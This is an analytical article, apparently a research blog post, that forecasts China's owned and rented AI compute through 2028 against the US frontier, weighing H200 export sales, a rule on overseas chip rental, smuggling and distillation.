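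The pool includes only the rented chips currently under lease, because a tenant keeps nothing when the lease ends. Dividing the pool by the number of chips in a frontier training run, or in a leading company's fleet, and tracking that ratio over time shows whether China is keeping up. If the pool doubles each year while the frontier grows 2.5-fold, the ratio falls to 80% of its starting value after one year and to about half after three.

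### How fast the frontier is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in training runs has grown faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and McGuire gives 4.2-fold a year for frontier runs since 2018, or a doubling about every six months.

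It is hard to tell whether that pace has continued. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest estimated training run grew about 3.9-fold a year, close to the trend. But the compute used to train OpenAI's flagship grew only 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody has published estimates for the closed American models of 2026. The hardware for a run on trend does exist. In 90 days, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could perform about six times the compute used to train Grok 4, which is the increase the trend predicts by about October 2026.

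Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If their compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would occupy about 1.6 million H100e for 90 days, or 3% of the roughly 50 million in the world. Two years later it would occupy 28 million, about 9% of the world's compute. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a run that large isn't impossible, but it would take a great deal of capacity away from customers. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a safer assumption for the years ahead, with 4.2-fold as an upper limit.

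### Two forecasts and an official figure

The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects China's compute to grow from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. That is 1.9-fold growth, so China's compute would shrink by about a quarter relative to a frontier growing 2.5-fold. Renting accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million increase. If renting stayed at its 2026 level, the total would reach only 7 million, or 1.5-fold growth. According to ServerNews, IFP also expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's compute in 2027, which leaves about 3.1 million H100e from Chinese-designed chips.

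Erich Grunewald made a much lower forecast earlier in 2026, but it covered only the chips China would acquire that year. His central figure was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 800,000 H100e (375,000 to 1.5 million). He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s, 25% to be Huawei chips made in China, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made for Huawei through proxies. He left out rented compute because the renter doesn't own it. For comparison, the campus Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was to house more than 300,000 B300-equivalents.

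Grunewald's 60% implies about 480,000 H200s, but the actual mix was very different. Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission in April that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just told the Senate that China had not bought any. Nvidia's later sales are consistent with at most 89,000. By December, Hindustan Times had reported that China had in effect blocked H200 imports to push companies towards domestic chips.

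Huawei will probably add much more compute in 2026 than Grunewald expected, since Epoch AI forecasts about 880,000 H100e against his 200,000. With the smaller Chinese designers included, and smuggling at Epoch AI's central rate for 2025, the total for 2026 is about 1.7 million H100e, which is twice Grunewald's central figure and slightly above the top of his range.

Chinese official data look more favourable to China. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reporting on a computing conference in Hunan, put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. This growth, about 2.5-fold, matches the world's. But the growth figure covers a period when Huawei was still using up its stockpile of Korean memory, and the official series has had unexplained jumps before.

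Forecasters in China don't expect that pace to last. A projection presented at the Hunan conference put China's stock at nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030. IDC and Inspur forecast 10,524 exaflops, which Global Times reports as 50.3% annual growth from 2025. Their figures imply faster growth at first, then an average of about 42% a year from 2026 to 2030. On either forecast, China's stock would grow far more slowly than the world's has been growing.

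### Three scenarios to 2028

The scenarios start from the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's figure for compute inside China at the end of 2025 is 1.8 million H100e. Subtracting 5% for losses and adding the 1.7 million gained in 2026 gives about 3.4 million. Another 1.2 million rented abroad brings the pool to 4.6 million. IFP's total is the same, with slightly more inside China and slightly less rented.

All three scenarios assume that the stock inside China loses 5% a year and that smugglers bring in 240,000 H100e a year. The smuggling figure is half of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, to account for the prosecutions and for Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations. The scenarios also assume that Chinese companies make 1.1 million H100e in 2027, about what IFP's totals imply, and 1.7 million in 2028. The 2028 figure uses Epoch AI's forecast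 of Huawei's Chinese memory supply, assumes continued production of chips with slower memory, and adds a quarter for other designers.

| Scenario | H200s bought, 2027 and 2028 | Rented at the end of 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules enforced, no H200s | None | 0.2 million in both years |
| Large H200 sales | 3 million, then 4.5 million | 0.2 million in both years |
| Open renting | None | 2.8 million, then 5 million |

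The H200 numbers are McGuire's assumptions for 2026 and 2027, moved back a year. The 2.8 million rented is IFP's forecast. SemiAnalysis forecasts nearly 4 gigawatts of leased capacity for 2029, and the 5 million is roughly what that capacity could power if Blackwell chips filled all of it.

The next table compares the results with the leading fleet, the frontier training run and a fixed benchmark, the Grok 4 run. The leading fleet is Google's, with 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, growing 2.5-fold a year to 12.5 million in 2026 and 78 million in 2028. The frontier run starts at the size of Grok 4 and grows 4.2-fold a year. The last column gives the number of Grok 4-sized runs the pool could do simultaneously in 90 days.

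| | Pool, end of 2027 | Pool, end of 2028 | Share of leading fleet | Frontier runs at once | Grok 4-sized runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, end of 2026 | | 4.6 million (2026) | 37% | 2.9 | 25 |
| Rules enforced, no H200s | 4.8 million | 6.5 million | 8% | 0.2 | 35 |
| Large H200 sales | 7.8 million | 13.8 million | 18% | 0.5 | 75 |
| Open renting | 7.4 million | 11.3 million | 14% | 0.4 | 61 |

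The pool grows in every scenario but still falls behind. To keep pace with a fleet growing 2.5-fold, China would need 11.5 million H100e by the end of 2027. Large H200 sales and open renting together would give it about 10.4 million.

No company could use the whole pool, so the last two columns overstate what China could train. After the discounts for competing uses, mixed chips and Huawei's software, one large company could put only about 1.4% of the pool into a single run. For a pool of 6.5 million H100e, that would be about 90,000 H100e, enough to finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

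If the rules are enforced, 2027 is the hardest year. The stock inside China grows by about a third, but the loss of rented chips cancels most of the gain. UBS expects the domestic share of China's AI chip supply to rise from 40% in 2025 to almost 90% in 2028, according to Hindustan Times. The enforced scenario has a similar domestic share of new chips in 2028, 88%, but the pool's size relative to the leading fleet still falls to less than a quarter of its 2026 level. A high domestic share can result from strong Chinese production or from few foreign chips getting in.

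### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time in the enforced scenario shows how much each part of the rule contributes.

| Change | Pool at the end of 2028 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 million | |
| McGuire's H200 sales | 13.8 million | +113% |
| Open renting | 11.3 million | +74% |
| Chinese output twice as high | 9.2 million | +42% |
| ChinaTalk's November figure of 4.8 million inside China as the starting stock | 7.7 million | +19% |
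| Smuggling stays at 480,000 a year | 6.9 million | +7% |
| Losses of 20% a year | 5.4 million | −17% |

H200 sales affect the size of the pool most. Smuggling causes much of the uncertainty about China's present stock, but it makes little difference to the forecast unless it grows well beyond Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025.

The growth of frontier runs matters more than any of these. If they grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2026 instead of 4.2-fold, the pool in the enforced scenario could do 0.65 of a frontier run in 2028 instead of 0.23, an increase of 180%. China does not directly control this growth, and analysts have tended to underestimate it. In October 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* forecast that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents (about 17 million H100e) in 2026, up from 3.67 million in 2025. Epoch AI now expects 23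 million H100e from Nvidia alone.

### What H200 sales would change

McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He used deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, including 4 million Ascend 950s (about 2 million H100e) in 2027. The output assumed in the scenarios is only 1.7 million H100e even in 2028, so his conclusion holds with some margin.

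One of his comparisons is out of date. He pointed out that if four Chinese companies split the chips equally, each could build a data centre with 750,000 H200s, three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, which was then the largest in operation. The largest is now Colossus 2, with about 1.2 million H100e, so each Chinese data centre would be less than two thirds as powerful.

Sales on that scale would require both Washington and Beijing to change policy. Demand seems to exist, since export applications filed by May 2026 already exceeded McGuire's 3 million. At $27,000 each, 3 million H200s would cost about $81 billion. More modestly, Beijing might admit the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. That would raise the enforced scenario's 2027 total from 4.8 million to 5.4 million, which would help China but leave it far short of what it needs to keep pace.

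IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that earlier generations of chips stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, and IFP expected Nvidia's faster release schedule to shorten that. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, so H200s delivered in 2028 would arrive near the end of that period. They would still be useful for serving users, and IFP estimated that Chinese labs could build H200 clusters that match Blackwell clusters in training power at about 50% higher cost.

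IFP's two papers measure the effect on newly made compute, which changes much faster than the total stock. In the Blackwell paper, American and partner companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, the United States gets three quarters of them, and China makes 167,000. The American advantage is then:

(0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

If smugglers divert 4% of American chips, China gains 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than it makes itself, and America's compute advantage falls to between 11x and 12x. According to IFP's later paper, unrestricted H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 6.7x and about 1.2x, depending on how many chips China buys and whether American developers can make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

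Selling chips to China could also slow frontier training. CNAS (2026) argues that chip supply will limit the American build-out for at least a year, so each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. IFP's smuggling example suggests this effect is small when few chips are involved. The American advantage is 11.2 if American companies lose the smuggled chips and 11.7 if chipmakers can produce extra chips to replace them. The effect would be larger with millions of chips, although selling Nvidia's existing H200 inventory would take little from American buyers, who mostly want newer models.

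### What the rental rule would change

ChinaTalk measures the effect of the November rule by how many months later China's frontier-usable compute reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. It estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. For its headline estimate of about six months, ChinaTalk therefore assumes that the rule stops a little over half of China's rented compute. Stopping all of it would cause a delay of about 11 months.

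About half the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty about how much compute rental the rule will stop. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told the Wall Street Journal that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access", but a consultant at Hutong Research expects middlemen to find capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

The scenarios give a longer delay than ChinaTalk's 11 months. With open renting, the pool would reach 6.5 million H100e around September 2027, about 15 months earlier than in the enforced scenario. Most of the difference probably comes from the scenarios' assumption that renting would otherwise have grown extremely fast, which may be too generous even without the rule. Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware.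 Under that cap, adding IFP's 1.8 million rented H100e would require partners to rent almost 1.9 million more to other customers. A Singapore-based company told the newspaper that such customers were hard to find outside the United States.

Reports from the companies roughly agree with ChinaTalk's estimate. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Zhipu's planned model with roughly 3 trillion parameters could slip to early 2027 or later, though better American defences against copying are also delaying it.

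Moonshot is an extreme case because it prefers to rent abroad. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and will be first in line for Chinese ones, so the same rule should delay them less. Even so, Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow.

### Falling behind while still able to train

A smaller relative pool doesn't make Chinese models worse by the same proportion, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If two developers use equally good methods, the one with less compute is behind by roughly:

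months behind = 12 × ln(compute advantage) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

ServerNews reports IFP's estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China. If only the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute counted, that disadvantage would put China about 23 months behind. If we also assume that better algorithms triple what each FLOP achieves every year, effective compute, which combines both gains, would grow 12.6-fold a year and the gap would be about 13 months.

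The measured gap is much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. (It applies the 16-fold advantage to all AI compute, which seems too high. With 72% of roughly 50 million H100e, the United States would have about eight times China's 4.6 million.)

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. Following closely lets Chinese developers distill stronger models, which means training their own models on the stronger models' answers, and reuse efficiency gains that American labs have already proved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes other ways that advances spread, including researchers changing employers and labs reconstructing methods from public information. Sometimes a lab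 only needs to learn that a breakthrough is possible.

These methods can replace a lot of compute, but American companies can block some of them. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it does not promise this will last. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, argues that closing export-control loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. The low end is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap if Chinese developers did not closely follow American ones. The high end would probably also require the compute gap to widen substantially.

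By the same formula, halving China's relative compute adds about three months to the gap if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about six months if they don't improve. In the enforced scenario, the pool's size relative to the leading fleet halves about twice by the end of 2028, so China would fall another seven to thirteen months behind.

Even with the rules enforced and no H200s, the whole pool could perform 25 runs the size of Grok 4 at once at the end of 2026 and 35 at the end of 2028. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, matching Grok 4 in mid-2028 would take about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Kimi K3's final run. About 7,000 H100e could do that in 90 days. A limit on chips can therefore keep China from training the newest models for years without preventing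 it from training models as capable as the best of 2025.

Algorithmic progress takes compute, because finding and testing new methods requires experiments. A developer with few chips therefore has more to gain from copying than from research, and depends more on what others publish or release. ChinaTalk argues from this that American labs could slow down without losing much of their lead, because if they held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait roughly six more months for models to learn from.

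Serving a model to millions of users takes chips, however the model was trained. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, speaking in Hunan, expects running models to take 85% of China's AI compute by 2030. If the country then has 10,000 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1.5 million H100e would be left for training. That is enough for eight simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4, but slightly less than a single frontier run would need at the end of 2026 if the historical trend has held.
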